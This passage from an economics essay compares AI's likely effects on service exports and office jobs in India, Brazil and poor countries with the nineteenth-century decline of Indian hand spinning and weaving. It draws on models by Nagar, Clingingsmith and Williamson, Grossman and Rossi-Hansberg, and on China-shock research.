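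That last case may be closer to AI's effect on office work. RIETI, a Japanese economic research institute, has published estimates that about 60% of jobs in advanced economies are highly exposed to AI, against 42% in emerging markets and 26% in low-income countries. Exposed jobs need not disappear, but the pattern fits poorly with a model in which machines replace unskilled workers. A country that exports garments might gain from AI while a country that exports software loses. In *The Global Impact of AI*, Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues (2025) make a country's results depend on its preparedness and its access to data and technology, as well as its exposure.

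### India's import bill

For decades, India has imported more goods than it has exported. It has covered most of the difference with service exports and money sent home by Indians working abroad. *AI's hidden cost for India*, a physicist's early 2026 article in The Pioneer, argues that AI threatens this arrangement in two ways. Indian firms and government departments will pay foreign suppliers for AI every month, much as they pay for imported energy. Meanwhile, AI will lower the price of the code review, customer support and document work that India exports.

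Suppose India's goods deficit is 100 and its net earnings from services and remittances are 95, which leaves a gap of 5. If cheaper AI cuts those earnings to 85, and India starts spending 5 a year on foreign AI, the gap grows to 20. Lost export earnings account for 10 of the extra 15, and AI imports for the other 5.

The column gives no estimate of either amount. The export side looks like the bigger risk for now. Under Development puts the Indian industry's yearly revenue at $283 billion, so a 10% fall in its prices with no increase in sales volume would cost about $28 billion a year. India's spending on imported AI would have to be very large to match that. India would also earn back some of that spending, because exporters who use AI can take on more work.

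A trade gap also tends to correct itself. If India earns too few dollars, the rupee falls, which makes Indian goods cheaper abroad and imports more expensive at home. The gap narrows, but Indians pay more for oil. So the lasting harm is again a worsening of the terms of trade, as in Korinek and Stiglitz's model. A sudden shortage of foreign currency is a separate danger. The columnist says it would be self-defeating for India to slow its use of AI, and worries more about whether India will own enough of the infrastructure.

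### Fewer things to sell

Poor countries without an IT industry had hoped to build one, so they have a different problem. According to Under Development, every country that has grown fast for a long period since 1950 has done so by exporting. South Korea began with wigs and plywood and worked up to cars and semiconductors. Exporting brought in foreign currency, provided many jobs and helped firms learn to do better work.

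Factories are already a weaker source of jobs than they were. Bangladesh's garment exports tripled between 2010 and 2024, but employment in the industry stayed flat. In Britain, Sweden and Italy, manufacturing's share of jobs began to fall when income per head was around $35,000 in today's money, but in India and much of sub-Saharan Africa it began to fall at about $1,800.

Office work for foreign customers was supposed to be the next step. But the work a company can send to Manila is usually digital, with clear instructions and results that are easy to check, which also makes it easier to automate.

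In a sequel, Under Development looks for other exports and finds that each falls short somewhere:

- **Data labelling**, in which people prepare examples for training AI, pays badly and moves quickly. Pay for some tasks in the Philippines fell from $10 to under one cent.
- **Food processing** employs few people. Farming employs many, but needs fewer as it becomes more productive.
- **Tourism** earned the whole of Africa $42.6 billion in 2024, about a seventh of what India earns from IT services.
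- **Data centres** employ only 100 to 200 people even at a very large site.
- **Migration** brings in far more money, about $654 billion a year in remittances to poor countries. But the Philippines has sent workers abroad on a large scale since 1974 without an industrial take-off.

The argument so far concerns lost export markets, including customers a country might otherwise have won. The obvious objection is that low-wage workers can use AI too. Under Development cites a study of roughly 5,000 customer-support workers in which an AI assistant made the newest workers 34% more productive but barely helped the most skilled. A Kenyan firm with AI might therefore take work from an expensive American one. Indian and Philippine service exporters were also still growing in the paper's latest figures.

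Under Development argues that the cost of running AI at a given level of ability has been falling by a factor of 10 to 50 each year, and that wages can't fall as fast. Even where people keep the work, the price of the AI alternative limits what they can charge. Posted rates for translation on Upwork, a freelance marketplace, fell by more than 20% after ChatGPT appeared.

According to trade theory, a country always has something to export, because it always makes something at a lower relative cost than other countries do. But that export may pay poorly, and people may learn little by making it.

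## The case that machines, not imports, took the work

Most Indian nationalists who wrote about the decline of the handlooms blamed the low tariffs on British goods. A few thought hand work would have shrunk anyway because machines made cloth so cheaply, according to *India's De-Industrialization Under British Rule* (Clingingsmith and Williamson, 2004). Tariffs were indeed low. In 1885 they averaged 3% in India, against about 30% in Latin America and the United States. But higher tariffs were meant to let Indians build their own mills, and a mill in Bombay could put a village spinner out of work as easily as one in Lancashire.

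Roy and Nagar both hold versions of the minority view. *Rewriting the history of Indian crafts and why that matters* (Roy, 2024) attributes the loss of work to technology. A power loom could move six times as fast as a handloom, and a machine could spin the same yarn with an eighth of the labour. By about 1900 cotton cloth cost a fifth of what it had in 1820. Cheap manufactured goods also made hand trades obsolete elsewhere in Asia and in Africa.

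Roy also thinks trade was important. In an earlier book, *Traditional Industry in the Economy of Colonial India* (1999), he called it the dominant source of change for Indian artisans between the 1870s and the 1930s, and thought it had created more than it destroyed. Leather and carpets, for example, became major exports. He later concluded that machines and free trade together had widened inequality among handloom weavers, rather than causing a uniform decline, and that design skill was one of the main factors separating those who did well from those who did not.

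Nagar is blunter and blames technology for nearly all the lost jobs. His simplest evidence is Britain, which mechanised without a flood of foreign cloth. He cites estimates that about 250,000 British cotton weavers lost their occupation to the power loom, and that Britain had half a million hand spinners just before spinning was mechanised. Together they made up at least 3% of a population of no more than 25 million. India lost about 4.6 million full-time jobs in hand spinning and weaving after 1860, equal to just under 2% of its 250 million people. More than 2% of Indians lost some income, since many spinners worked part-time. Imports did not cause the British losses, though British workers could find new jobs more easily because mills that exported all over the world were hiring.

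The second fall in the number of Indian weavers, after 1900, also fits his view, because the flying shuttle caused it while imports were losing market share.

### Two Indias without trade

These cases show that machines can destroy hand work without imports. To estimate how much of India's loss would have happened anyway, Nagar built a model of the Indian economy and fitted it to prices, wages and output for seven years between 1820 and 1940. He then compared the observed path with two hypothetical Indias that had no foreign trade. In one, which he calls "Gandhian", people keep using early nineteenth-century tools. In the other, mills open in 1880 and are as productive as India's real mills were.

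The model has five kinds of work: growing cotton, spinning it, weaving by hand, weaving in mills, and a large remainder, mostly farming. Output in each is A × L^g, where L is the number of workers and A measures their productivity. The exponent g is below 1, so each extra worker adds a little less than the one before. Nagar sets g at 0.75 for hand weaving, so twice as many weavers make 68% more cloth. He sets it at 0.95 for mills, so twice as many workers make 93% more.

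Households in the model spend a nearly constant share of their income on cloth, so they buy more when it gets cheaper. They buy mill cloth and handloom cloth in fixed proportions. This fits the record from 1900 to 1938, when the ratio between the two barely changed even though their relative price changed a lot. A family might, for example, buy plain mill cloth for the men and patterned handloom saris for the women. The assumption of fixed proportions guarantees that handlooms survive the arrival of machines, so researchers cannot use the model to test whether they would have.

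When Nagar closes the border in his model, India has to make all the cloth it wears. Prices and wages adjust until supply matches demand, which determines how many people work in each trade. The table shows his results for weavers, including those in mills, in millions. The observed figures for the years up to 1860 come from the model and are slightly lower than his direct estimates.

| Year | Observed | No trade, machines from 1880 | No trade, no machines | Trade's share of the gap |
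|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1820 | 2.52 | 2.81 | 2.81 | 100% |
| 1840 | 2.37 | 3.05 | 3.05 | 100% |
| 1860 | 2.36 | 3.05 | 3.05 | 100% |
| 1880 | 1.69 | 1.85 | 3.30 | 10% |
| 1900 | 2.87 | 3.23 | 4.66 | 20% |
| 1920 | 2.52 | 2.89 | 5.24 | 14% |
| 1940 | 2.28 | 2.52 | 6.48 | 6% |

In 1900 India had 2.87 million weavers. Without trade or machines it would have had 4.66 million, a gap of 1.79 million. Machines alone would have reduced the number to 3.23 million, so they account for 1.43 million of the gap. Trade accounts for the other 0.36 million, or 20%, and its share is lower in every other year from 1880 on.

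Most of these missing jobs never existed. India had more weavers in 1900 than in 1820, and the 4.66 million are weavers its larger population would have needed if all cloth were still woven by hand.

"Trade" in this calculation includes India's exports of raw cotton as well as its imports of cloth. Those exports made yarn more expensive in India. During the American Civil War, foreign mills that could not get American cotton adapted their machines to the short fibres of north Indian cotton. Until then, mostly hand spinners had used that cotton. Nagar thinks cotton exports probably hurt handloom weavers more than any other part of trade did.

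### Would a closed India have had mills?

In Nagar's model, trade causes the whole loss before 1880, because he assumes that an India closed to trade would not yet have had mills. The loss at that stage is smaller, about 690,000 weavers in 1860. Trade's share drops from 100% in 1860 to 10% in 1880 because of the date he chose for the machines to arrive.

The later results depend just as heavily on the assumption that India would have mechanised without trade. Nagar acknowledges that India imported almost all its mill machinery and, at first, many of its managers and skilled workers. According to Roy, the cotton mills of western India also owed their origin to profits from exporting cotton and opium and from selling British goods. In a later article, Roy argues that contact with Europe brought useful knowledge to India, though large areas saw little of it.

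Suppose a closed India had mechanised only half as much as Nagar assumes, so that machines removed half as many weaving jobs. It would then have had about 3.94 million weavers in 1900, and trade would account for 60% of the gap. If it had not mechanised at all, trade would account for all of the gap.

But a country can keep out cloth and still import looms. The nationalists wanted roughly that, and Nagar's second India is a reasonable picture of what might have happened. His results are more convincing as an estimate of the effects of a ban on foreign cloth than as a description of an isolated India.

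Some of his other simplifications exaggerate the effect of trade. He treats Indian mill cloth as a perfect substitute for British cloth, although Indian mills mostly used shorter fibres and spun coarser yarn. He assumes the mills could expand at almost constant cost. He also counts the mill owners' large mark-up as extra income for Indians, although part of it only repaid the cost of the machinery. These assumptions make it too easy for an India closed to trade to replace imports, which raises employment in that scenario and makes trade look more harmful.

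A rough calculation without the model supports the same conclusion. India's net imports of cloth in 1900 were 2,118 million square yards. An Indian mill weaver made about 19,000 square yards a year, so Indian mills would have needed only about 111,000 more weavers to produce all of it. Making it on handlooms would have taken more than 5 million more weavers, although Indians would not have bought nearly as much cloth at handloom prices.

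India's jute mills, which made sacking and other coarse cloth, employed about 300,000 people in the early twentieth century and outcompeted Britain's without tariffs. Nagar (2025) explains the contrast with cotton by how much more labour Indian mills used than British ones. They used more in both industries, but in jute the difference was small enough for low Indian wages to offset it.

### Spinners and the mills of Bombay

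Nagar finds an even larger role for machines in spinning. Jobs collapse between 1860 and 1900 both on the observed path and in the closed India with machines. Hand spinning keeps growing only without machines. However, the model is weaker evidence here than for weaving, because Nagar assumes that all spinning moves to mills in 1880.

The trade figures are more persuasive. Between 1860 and 1880 the output of hand-spun yarn fell by 61 million pounds a year, while the output of Indian mills rose from almost none to 81 million. Over the same period India changed from a net importer of 31 million pounds of yarn to a net exporter of 34 million. Imported yarn therefore can't explain why hand spinners lost so much work in those years.

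Imported cloth complicates this case because it contained yarn spun in Lancashire. At 5.2 square yards to the pound, India's net cloth imports in 1880 contained about 256 million pounds of yarn, more than the country's own yarn output. Spinning that much by hand would have taken nearly 7 million women working full-time, but Indian mills could have done it with about 110,000 workers. Once the mills existed, even a complete ban on foreign cloth would therefore have saved few spinning jobs.

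India's net yarn exports in 1900, much of which went to China, equalled the output of about 6.5 million hand spinners, more than the number of spinning jobs India had lost. The Chinese government had tried to block spinning machinery during the nineteenth century, but this did not protect its spinners from yarn made by machines elsewhere.

### Dear grain before 1810

Clingingsmith and Williamson begin their account around 1750, seventy years before Nagar's model does. For the period up to 1810, they mainly blame expensive food rather than machines or imports.

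Their argument starts with the break-up of the Mughal Empire, which had ruled most of India. The rulers who replaced it took at least half the crop, compared with at most 40% under the Mughals, so peasants had less reason to invest in their land. Wars drew men and animals away from farming. When an Afghan army invaded in 1759, the cost of hiring bullocks between Benares and Patna rose by 500%, although that route was nearly 600 kilometres from the fighting. Droughts also became more frequent, rising from about one year in ten in the 1730s to two years in five by 1813.

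Poor harvests made grain expensive, and workers who lived close to subsistence needed higher money wages to eat. Weavers could not pass on the cost, because the world market set the price of cloth. Clingingsmith and Williamson measure this effect by the "own wage", which is the money wage divided by the price of cloth. If a worker earns 3 rupees a month and a piece of cloth sells for 6, the own wage is half a piece. If grain then doubles in price and the wage has to rise to 6 rupees, the own wage becomes a whole piece. Labour now costs twice as much in cloth, although the worker eats no better.

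By their estimates, the own wage in Indian textiles more than doubled between 1765 and 1810, while in England it rose much more slowly. With 1775 set at 100, the ratio of the English own wage to the Indian one fell to 56 in 1815 and 26 in 1845. More than half of the fall came before 1805, when most British cloth was still made in cottages.

Between 1810 and 1860 the pressure came mainly from cloth prices, as factories and cheaper shipping drove down the world price. The own wage (the wage divided by the price of cloth) more than doubled again.

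Clingingsmith and Williamson use prices because few early figures exist for jobs or output. But they also had no wage figures between 1750 and 1807, so they drew a straight line between the two dates. That makes the size of the early rise uncertain, even if grain did become much more expensive.

Estimating the number of jobs from the own wage is even harder. In Clingingsmith and Williamson's model, the number of textile workers is proportional to the own wage raised to the power −1/(1−g), where g is the same kind of exponent as in Nagar's model. With Nagar's value of 0.75 for hand weaving, doubling the own wage would destroy fifteen-sixteenths of the jobs, a loss that plainly did not happen. Clingingsmith and Williamson sensibly use the formula only for the direction of change.

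Nagar doubts that industry declined at all in the eighteenth century. He thinks Mughal rule had contributed little to farm productivity, so its end should not have done much damage. The East India Company bought cloth with Indian tax money, which could explain why Bengal's handlooms stayed busy in that century. Nagar points out that these purchases don't explain why the looms used more yarn between 1815 and 1860. He accepts that weaving's share of employment probably fell before 1860, but dates the main loss of jobs later.

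Nagar has the better case on timing for ordinary cloth, because he measures how much yarn the weavers used. Clingingsmith and Williamson may still be right about fine export cloth, whose prices they mostly use for the early years. Their method can't show whether machines or imports were responsible after 1810, because cheap power-loom cloth would have hurt hand weavers and raised the own wage whether it was made in Manchester or Bombay.

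### If Brazil built its own agent

The bookkeepers of São Paulo lost their jobs to a Californian AI agent that cost 30 a month, half of what their employer had paid them. If Brazil now blocks foreign suppliers and a Brazilian company offers a similar agent for 45, the accounting firm still saves 15 by replacing the bookkeepers, so they still lose their jobs. But the 45 goes to a Brazilian supplier, so Brazil's income is 100, compared with 70 when the firm bought from California, before counting anything the bookkeepers earn elsewhere.

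The block has raised Brazil's income by 30 without saving any bookkeeping jobs. In practice the gain would be smaller, because the Brazilian supplier would probably have to pay for foreign chips or computing power, much as Bombay's mills paid for British machinery. Even so, if local firms would automate anyway, keeping out foreign suppliers affects who earns the profit much more than who keeps a job. This doesn't refute the pessimists' case, which is also about lost income and skills.

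The block would save jobs if the Brazilian agent cost 65, because the firm's bookkeepers would then be cheaper. It would also save them if no Brazilian agent existed. India was in roughly that position before 1860, when British machines undercut its weavers and it had hardly any mills of its own. Such protection lasts only until someone at home builds a cheap enough machine. That may take less time with AI than it did with cotton, since firms can download open-weight models.

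The new machines may also be far from the people they replace. In 1939, Bombay Presidency, a province on the west coast, had 58% of India's cotton mill workers, while Bihar and neighbouring Orissa had two small mills between them. Nagar suggests that by then Bombay's mills, rather than Manchester's, were to blame for the losses in places like Bihar. A Brazilian ban on foreign AI agents could likewise create jobs for programmers in São Paulo while bookkeepers in smaller cities lost theirs.

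None of this helps people who lose foreign work, such as Opendoor's former staff in India, because their country has no import to block.

### Telling the two causes apart

For AI, the most useful evidence would come from countries that are alike except in where their AI comes from. Imagine that over five years bookkeeping jobs fall by 20% in a country that imports its AI agents, by 16% in one that builds its own, and by 2% in one that uses hardly any. AI use would account for 18 percentage points of the importing country's loss, but 14 of those (16 − 2) would have gone with home-built agents too. Importing the agents would account for only the other 4 points, or 22% of the loss due to AI. Nagar does the same subtraction with two imaginary Indias instead of real countries.

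A simpler check is to compare job losses in countries that import AI with losses in countries that export it. If American bookkeepers lose work as fast as Brazilian ones, imports are unlikely to be the main reason for Brazil's losses, just as they could not explain the ruin of Britain's handloom weavers. The comparison would have to allow for wages, since an American firm saves more by replacing a better-paid bookkeeper and may do so sooner.

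Economists could also study what firms do when a foreign supplier raises its prices or leaves a country. If the firms hire bookkeepers again, access to the foreign service was keeping people out of those jobs. If they switch to a local AI agent, the jobs would have disappeared even without the import. The response in the first few months could be misleading, because firms may hire temporary staff while they look for another supplier.

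*Occupational Tasks, Automation, and Economic Growth* (2025) cites work by the economist Dani Rodrik, who found that both globalisation and labour-saving technology contributed to the deindustrialisation of recent decades.

The two causes can also be hard to separate because imports can push firms to automate. *Demand-pull, technology-push, and the direction of technological change* (2021) cites research showing that competition from Chinese goods spurred innovation in the firms that faced it. Suppose a foreign accounting service undercuts a São Paulo firm, which responds by buying a Brazilian AI agent and dismissing its bookkeepers. An economist making a simple count would attribute those job losses to technology, since the firm imported nothing. But without the foreign competitor, the bookkeepers might have kept their jobs for years. To divide the losses between the two causes, the economist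 would have to estimate when the firm would have automated without foreign competition. Nagar had to assume a date for this when he chose 1880.

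## The case that cheap imports leave the buying country better off

The optimistic view is that cheap AI services benefit the buying country in the same way as cheap cloth. In this view, customers spend what they save on other things, businesses hire to meet that demand, and the people who lost their old jobs move to work that their country does relatively well.

### Contracts for coffee

A country can gain from trade even if foreigners are better at everything. For example, a worker at home might be able to draft 1 contract or grow 2 tonnes of coffee a month, while a foreign worker with an AI system could draft 100 contracts or grow 5 tonnes. The foreign worker gives up 0.05 tonnes of coffee to draft a contract, while the home worker gives up 2 tonnes. If the price of a contract is between those two amounts of coffee, both countries gain when the home country exports coffee and imports contracts.

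Before the country trades, 40 of its workers draft contracts. Then it starts to import 40 contracts a month, giving 1 tonne of coffee for each.

| | Coffee grown | Coffee paid for contracts | Coffee left |
|---|---|---|---|
| No trade | 120 | 0 | 120 |
| All 40 drafters move to coffee | 200 | 40 | 160 |
| 20 of them move | 160 | 40 | 120 |
| None of them finds work | 120 | 40 | 80 |

If all the drafters move, the country has as many contracts as before and 40 more tonnes of coffee. Even the former drafters gain, because they still earn 2 tonnes a month and contracts now cost half as much. If none of them finds work, the country loses 40 tonnes.

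The country breaks even if half of the 40 displaced workers find other work, because an imported contract costs half as much as a home-made one. If the import price were 0.2 tonnes, only 4 of them would need to find work. Very cheap imports can therefore make a country richer in total even if most of the displaced workers stay idle, though those workers would be much poorer.

The example also assumes that former drafters grow coffee as well as anyone else and that there is land for them. The imported contracts must be as good as the old ones, and the country must lose no skills it will need later. Foreigners must also buy the extra coffee without its price falling. If coffee became so cheap that a contract cost 2 tonnes, the gain would disappear.

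### When only some of the tasks go abroad

Firms often send some tasks abroad and keep the rest. Grossman and Rossi-Hansberg (2006) showed in *Trading Tasks* that this can raise the wages of the workers whose tasks move abroad.

In their model, making a product involves many tasks, some easier to send abroad than others. Firms send the easiest tasks first and stop at the one that costs the same in both places. Every easier task costs less abroad, so firms save money on it. If I is the share of tasks sent abroad and t(i) measures how costly task i is to send, the average cost of all the tasks, as a fraction of the cost of doing them at home, is:

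Ω = (1 − I) + (the sum of t(i) over the tasks sent abroad) ÷ t(I)

Suppose t(i) rises steadily from 1 for the easiest task to 2 for the hardest. If firms send 20% of the tasks abroad, Ω is 0.983, a saving of 1.7%. If they send 50%, Ω is 0.917, a saving of 8.3%.

In a small country that makes two products and sells them at world prices, workers receive the whole saving from sending tasks abroad. The industry that uses more of their labour becomes more profitable, so it expands and bids up their wages until the extra profit is gone. The wage is proportional to 1/Ω, so it rises by 7% when the share of tasks sent abroad rises from 20% to 50%. Grossman and Rossi-Hansberg call this the productivity effect, because it works as if each worker had become more productive. It applies to accountants and programmers as well as to less skilled workers.

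Two other effects can outweigh it. In a large country, the expanding industry may drive down the price of its product, and wages with it. In a country with more kinds of workers than products, workers whose tasks have moved abroad must compete for the tasks that remain. If the country in this example made a single product with two kinds of labour, and firms could substitute moderately between them (an elasticity of 1), sending more tasks abroad at the 50% mark would raise the affected workers' wages only if their kind of task made up more than about 85% of costs. In such a country, moving the first tasks abroad always lowers those wages, because firms have no savings yet from tasks already abroad.

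An AI agent may take over a whole block of tasks that are equally easy to hand over. In an appendix, Grossman and Rossi-Hansberg show that in a small country with one product, the productivity effect disappears while firms are moving such a block abroad, and wages fall as fast as the cost of having the tasks done there.

They also assume that everyone who loses a task finds another, so their result about wages can't show that displaced workers will find work.

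There is some evidence from goods trade that imported inputs help local producers. *Places versus people* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2025) reviews research showing that Japanese areas whose industries faced large increases in Chinese imports gained jobs, partly because firms there could buy cheaper components. Another study it cites estimated that job gains from imported inputs offset most of the losses from imported finished goods in Japan and South Korea. That study also found sizeable gains from inputs in Germany, but none in the United States, Britain or France.

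*To Find Relative Earnings Gains After the China Shock, Look Upstream* (Pierce, Schott and Tello-Trillo, 2026) finds that American workers outside manufacturing earned relatively more when Chinese competition made their employers' inputs cheaper. The gains were smaller for low earners and people new to their firms, and manufacturing workers got none. Since businesses often buy AI services as inputs, studies like this one may be a better guide to AI than studies of imported shirts.

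### Where experts are scarce

In a poor country, an imported service may displace hardly any local producers. A shopkeeper in a small town would pay up to 50 for advice on a lease, but the nearest lawyer charges 100, so she signs without any. If an imported AI service charges 10, she is 40 better off and no lawyer has lost a client.

The country can gain even if some customers stop using their lawyers. Suppose eight of ten users are like the shopkeeper and two used to pay a lawyer. The eight gain 320 between them and the other two save 180, a total of 500, while the lawyers lose 200. The country is better off by 300 even if those lawyers never find other work.

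A 2024 Project Syndicate article makes this case for India, concluding that the country has far more to gain from AI than to lose, while accepting that AI threatens its back-office jobs. Over half of India's fifth-graders can't read at a second-grade level. Its courts have more than 50 million pending cases, most of them in lower courts that are badly short of staff. Doctors' instructions are usually in English, which only about 15% of Indians speak. The article proposes AI tutors that speak a child's own dialect, assistants that take patients' medical histories, and tools that help court clerks prepare cases.

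In *The real choice confronting developing countries*, Venkatesan (2026) extends the argument to people with little schooling. He writes that a smallholder with a digital farming adviser can raise productivity by 30%, and that a vegetable seller can double her earnings in 18 months by using AI to manage stock and prices. He gives no source for either figure. He also warns that online platforms could take the sellers' gains through high fees.

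One of Venkatesan's examples shows how quickly the argument changes when workers are plentiful. A garment factory needs 50 workers with AI instead of 500 without it, so it would have to sell ten times as many clothes to keep all 500. Venkatesan expects suppliers and distributors to hire many of the other 450 as production grows, but this again assumes that displaced workers will find other jobs.

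The scarcity argument is therefore strong for some occupations and weak for others. India has too few court staff but plenty of programmers. Even where experts are scarce, an AI diagnosis is of limited use to a patient who cannot get the medicine. Cheap AI advice might also discourage students from training as lawyers or doctors, which would prolong the shortage.

### Selling services in return

A country that buys AI services has to sell something to pay for them. Baldwin and Forslid (2020), in *Globotics and Development*, expected poor countries to sell more services. They imagined a world in which robots leave few factory jobs and digital technology makes many services easy to trade. Factories would then bring in export income but employ few people, as oil wells do. Office workers in poor countries could sell their labour directly to foreigners without making goods. More countries would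 therefore develop through services, as India has, rather than through manufacturing, as China has.

Baldwin and Forslid divide globalisation into three stages. In the first, during the nineteenth century, transport became cheap but industrial know-how stayed in the rich countries, which industrialised while poorer ones lost industry. In the second, from about 1990, better communications allowed companies to move stages of production abroad, and they took their know-how with them. The Canadian firm Bombardier, for example, taught Mexicans to make tails for its business jets. In the third, people sell their labour across borders without moving. Importing an AI agent to do a firm's accounts may be closer to the first stage, since the firm gets the finished accounts but learns little about how to build the agent.

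India's share of world services trade rose from 2% in 2005 to 4.3% in 2024, according to the economics blog Conversable Economist. But the government's chief economic adviser, V. Anantha Nageswaran, doubts that services can replace manufacturing. He argues that successful service firms can work around weak public institutions, so they put less pressure on the government to improve those institutions than factories do.

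The bigger problem is that Baldwin and Forslid assumed technology would cut labour's share of costs in manufacturing but leave it unchanged in services, which seemed reasonable in 2020. AI can cut labour's share in services too, which makes low wages less of an advantage.

Suppose the labour for a report costs 100 in America. In India it costs 20, plus 10 to manage the work from a distance, so the American customer saves 70. Now suppose AI does nine-tenths of the work for a fee of 2 in either country. The report then costs 12 in America and 4 in India, plus the cost of managing the work from a distance. If managing it still costs 10, the Indian report costs 14 and the work goes back to America, as it did at Opendoor. If managing it costs only 1, the Indian report costs 5 and India keeps the order, but it earns only 2 in wages from each report, down from 20. India would need ten times as many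 orders to keep the same number of people at work, so its service exports could end up employing few people, as oil wells do.

### Chinese imports and American workers

The "China shock", the surge of Chinese manufactured goods into the United States in the 1990s and 2000s, is the best-measured modern test of whether displaced workers move. China's share of world manufacturing exports rose from 3.1% in 1991 to 17.6% in 2015.

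In *The China Syndrome*, Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2013) compared US local labour markets that had specialised in goods China began to export, such as furniture, with those that faced little Chinese competition. A simple comparison could mislead, because imports also rise when Americans want more of a product or when American firms get worse at making it. They therefore used the growth of China's exports to other rich countries to isolate the increase that came from China itself.

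Researchers found higher unemployment, lower wages and fewer people in the labour force in the parts of the United States exposed to Chinese competition. That competition explained about a quarter of the fall in American manufacturing employment between 1990 and 2007. *How the China trade shock impacted U.S. manufacturing workers and labor markets* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2025) puts the loss from 2000 to 2007 at 1.5 to 2 million manufacturing jobs. *Import Competition and the Great U.S. Employment Sag of the 2000s* (Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues, 2014) estimates a net loss of 2.0 to 2.4 million jobs between 1999 and 2011, after allowing for effects on other industries.

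Chinese competition stopped intensifying around 2010, but Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2021), in *On the Persistence of the China Shock*, found that exposed areas still had lower employment and incomes in 2019. About 86% of the fall in manufacturing employment showed up as a fall in the overall employment rate. Only immigrants and American-born adults aged 25 to 39 left these areas in noticeable numbers. Bertrand (2021), in *Comments and Discussion*, observed that the expected migration to places with better job prospects largely did not happen.

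Places with fewer graduates and a narrower range of industries suffered most. But places have also adjusted slowly to job losses that imports did not cause. American coal mining shrank from 263,600 workers in 1979 to 80,400 in 2000, mainly because of changes in technology and energy demand. Employment rates in coal areas stayed low for decades, and their populations did not fall much until well after 2000.

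In their 2025 chapter, Autor and colleagues followed individual workers as well as places. By 2013, areas exposed to import competition had gained enough jobs outside manufacturing to replace the ones they lost. But most of the new jobs went to people who had not held the old ones, including many young adults, immigrants and women. The growth was largely in shops, restaurants, health care and schools, and about two-thirds of the overall increase in employment was in jobs with earnings in the bottom third. Because the population grew faster than the number of jobs, the employment rate stayed low.

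Few of the original manufacturing workers moved to other industries. Most stayed in manufacturing until they retired, but their earnings grew more slowly, and some stopped working. By 2019 the best-paid third had roughly caught up with similar workers elsewhere, while employment among the lowest-paid third had fallen sharply. More than half of the long-run decline in manufacturing employment came from young people who never entered the industry.

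### Later reassessments

Comparing areas more and less exposed to imports does not by itself show how imports affect national employment. If employment falls by 3% in one group of towns and rises by 1% in another, the gap is 4 percentage points, but the country may have lost few jobs overall. This is one reason estimates differ so much. The Archbridge Institute, an American think tank, cites supply-chain research in which Chinese imports slightly increased total American employment between 2000 and 2007. Factory jobs disappeared in the Midwest and South, while service jobs grew on the coasts.

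Critics also question the size and causes of the losses. A critique published by AEI, a think tank in Washington, points out that one follow-up by the original researchers found an effect on manufacturing employment 15% smaller than their first estimate, while another found differences between areas nearly three times as large. Another AEI article argues that the 2008 financial crisis made it much harder for displaced workers to find jobs. In *Currency Pegs, Trade Imbalances and Unemployment*, Kim, De la Barrea and Fukui (2026) partly blame China's exchange-rate policy, which kept its currency from rising against the dollar, but still find that the United States gained overall.

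American shoppers benefited from cheap Chinese imports. In *What are the Price Effects of Trade?*, Jaravel and Sager (2019) estimated that consumer prices fell by 1.91% for each percentage point by which China increased its share of the American market. They calculate that by 2007 the average household had gained $1,500 a year in purchasing power. They put the total gain at $411,464 for each job lost, in industries where average pay was about $40,000 a year.

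The gain per job lost depends heavily on how many lost jobs are counted. The United States had about 116 million households in 2007, so $1,500 each comes to roughly $174 billion a year. Dividing that by the 1.5 to 2 million manufacturing jobs that Autor and colleagues estimate were lost gives $87,000 to $116,000 per job, still more than twice the average pay.

More than half of the gain came from American producers cutting their own prices, largely by accepting lower profit margins. That part was mostly a transfer from the owners of American firms to their customers. Imported AI could likewise lead a country's lawyers to cut their fees, which would benefit even clients who never used AI.

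Even large savings for consumers did not compensate every area. Autor and colleagues compared local income losses with estimates of the average national gain. With a gain of 0.22%, a figure from standard trade models, areas with about a third of the population were worse off. With a gain of 1.25%, based on Jaravel and Sager's work, areas with 6.3% of the population were still worse off.

These results count against the claim that displaced workers quickly move to better work, but they do not overturn the case for gains from trade. If only 14% of the contract drafters in the coffee example found new jobs, the country would still come out ahead as long as an imported contract cost less than 0.28 tonnes of coffee, or 14% of what it cost at home. That assumption is pessimistic, because the 86% figure for the China shock compares exposed areas with less exposed ones and leaves out any jobs that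 cheaper imports created across the country. An AI service could easily cost less than 14% of the home price if the supplier does not keep most of the saving. But the drafters would bear most of the losses, and the American evidence suggests that many would still be bearing them ten years later.

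## Is office work like spinning and weaving?

Cheap imports put most of India's hand spinners out of work within about forty years. Hand weavers lost much of their market, yet they wove nearly twice as much cloth in 1940 as in 1820. Whether office workers are closer to the spinners or the weavers depends on why handlooms survived and whether the same reasons apply to accounts, contracts and tax advice.

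### Why handlooms survived

The power loom's main advantage was its speed on plain cloth. Complicated patterns and multiple colours slowed it down, because someone had to keep changing the thread that runs across the cloth. Slow work was less of a problem on a handloom, which tied up much less money. Nagar therefore thinks mills took over simple garments such as men's white dhotis, while hand weavers kept decorated saris and wedding clothes.

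Power looms took over the middle of the market, but hand weavers kept some of the trade in the finest and coarsest cloth. Power looms could not weave the patterns in the fine jamdani muslins of Dacca, and weavers in the Punjab went on making rough cloth, often from hand-spun yarn. Roy gives three reasons why crafts survived in India, as they have elsewhere: customers preferred the handmade product, no machine could make it, or labour was plentiful enough for hand work to pay.

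Weavers also benefited from the machines that ruined the spinners. Machine-spun yarn reached Dacca in 1824, according to a British official who lived there, and weavers were eager to buy it because it lowered their costs. Government officers later tested it and found it more even and less likely to break than hand-spun yarn of the same fineness. A woman choosing a sari might care a great deal about its border, but few customers cared who had spun the thread, so spinners had almost no speciality to fall back on.

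By 1880 power looms had taken over production of most of the cloth they were suited to making. Over the next sixty years Indians bought, on average, about 38 square yards of handloom cloth for every 100 of power-loom cloth. Because relative prices hardly affected this ratio after 1900, Nagar concludes that the two kinds of cloth had largely stopped competing. But a government committee that studied the industry in 1942 thought price competition still mattered most. Nagar's evidence isn't decisive, since his handloom prices are estimates.

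Meanwhile, weavers were buying better tools. Roy, in *Tools and Techniques*, lists the flying shuttle, frame-mounted looms and the Jacquard, a device that controls complicated patterns. He attributes part of the rise in output per weaver to a shift from part-time to full-time, specialised work. Roy (2002), in *Acceptance of innovations in early twentieth century Indian weaving*, argues that weavers adopted these tools because their markets and ways of organising work were changing, not because they were becoming less competitive. Some places and groups adopted the tools much more than others.

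Better tools did not protect weavers' jobs, and the number of weavers fell a second time after 1900. Those who remained earned no more than before, because customers would buy only a limited amount of handloom cloth, even at lower prices. In one town in central India, prices fell after the department of industries supplied flying shuttles, and the weavers' caste resolved to burn the new shuttles and go back to the old kind.

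### An accounting firm in four stages

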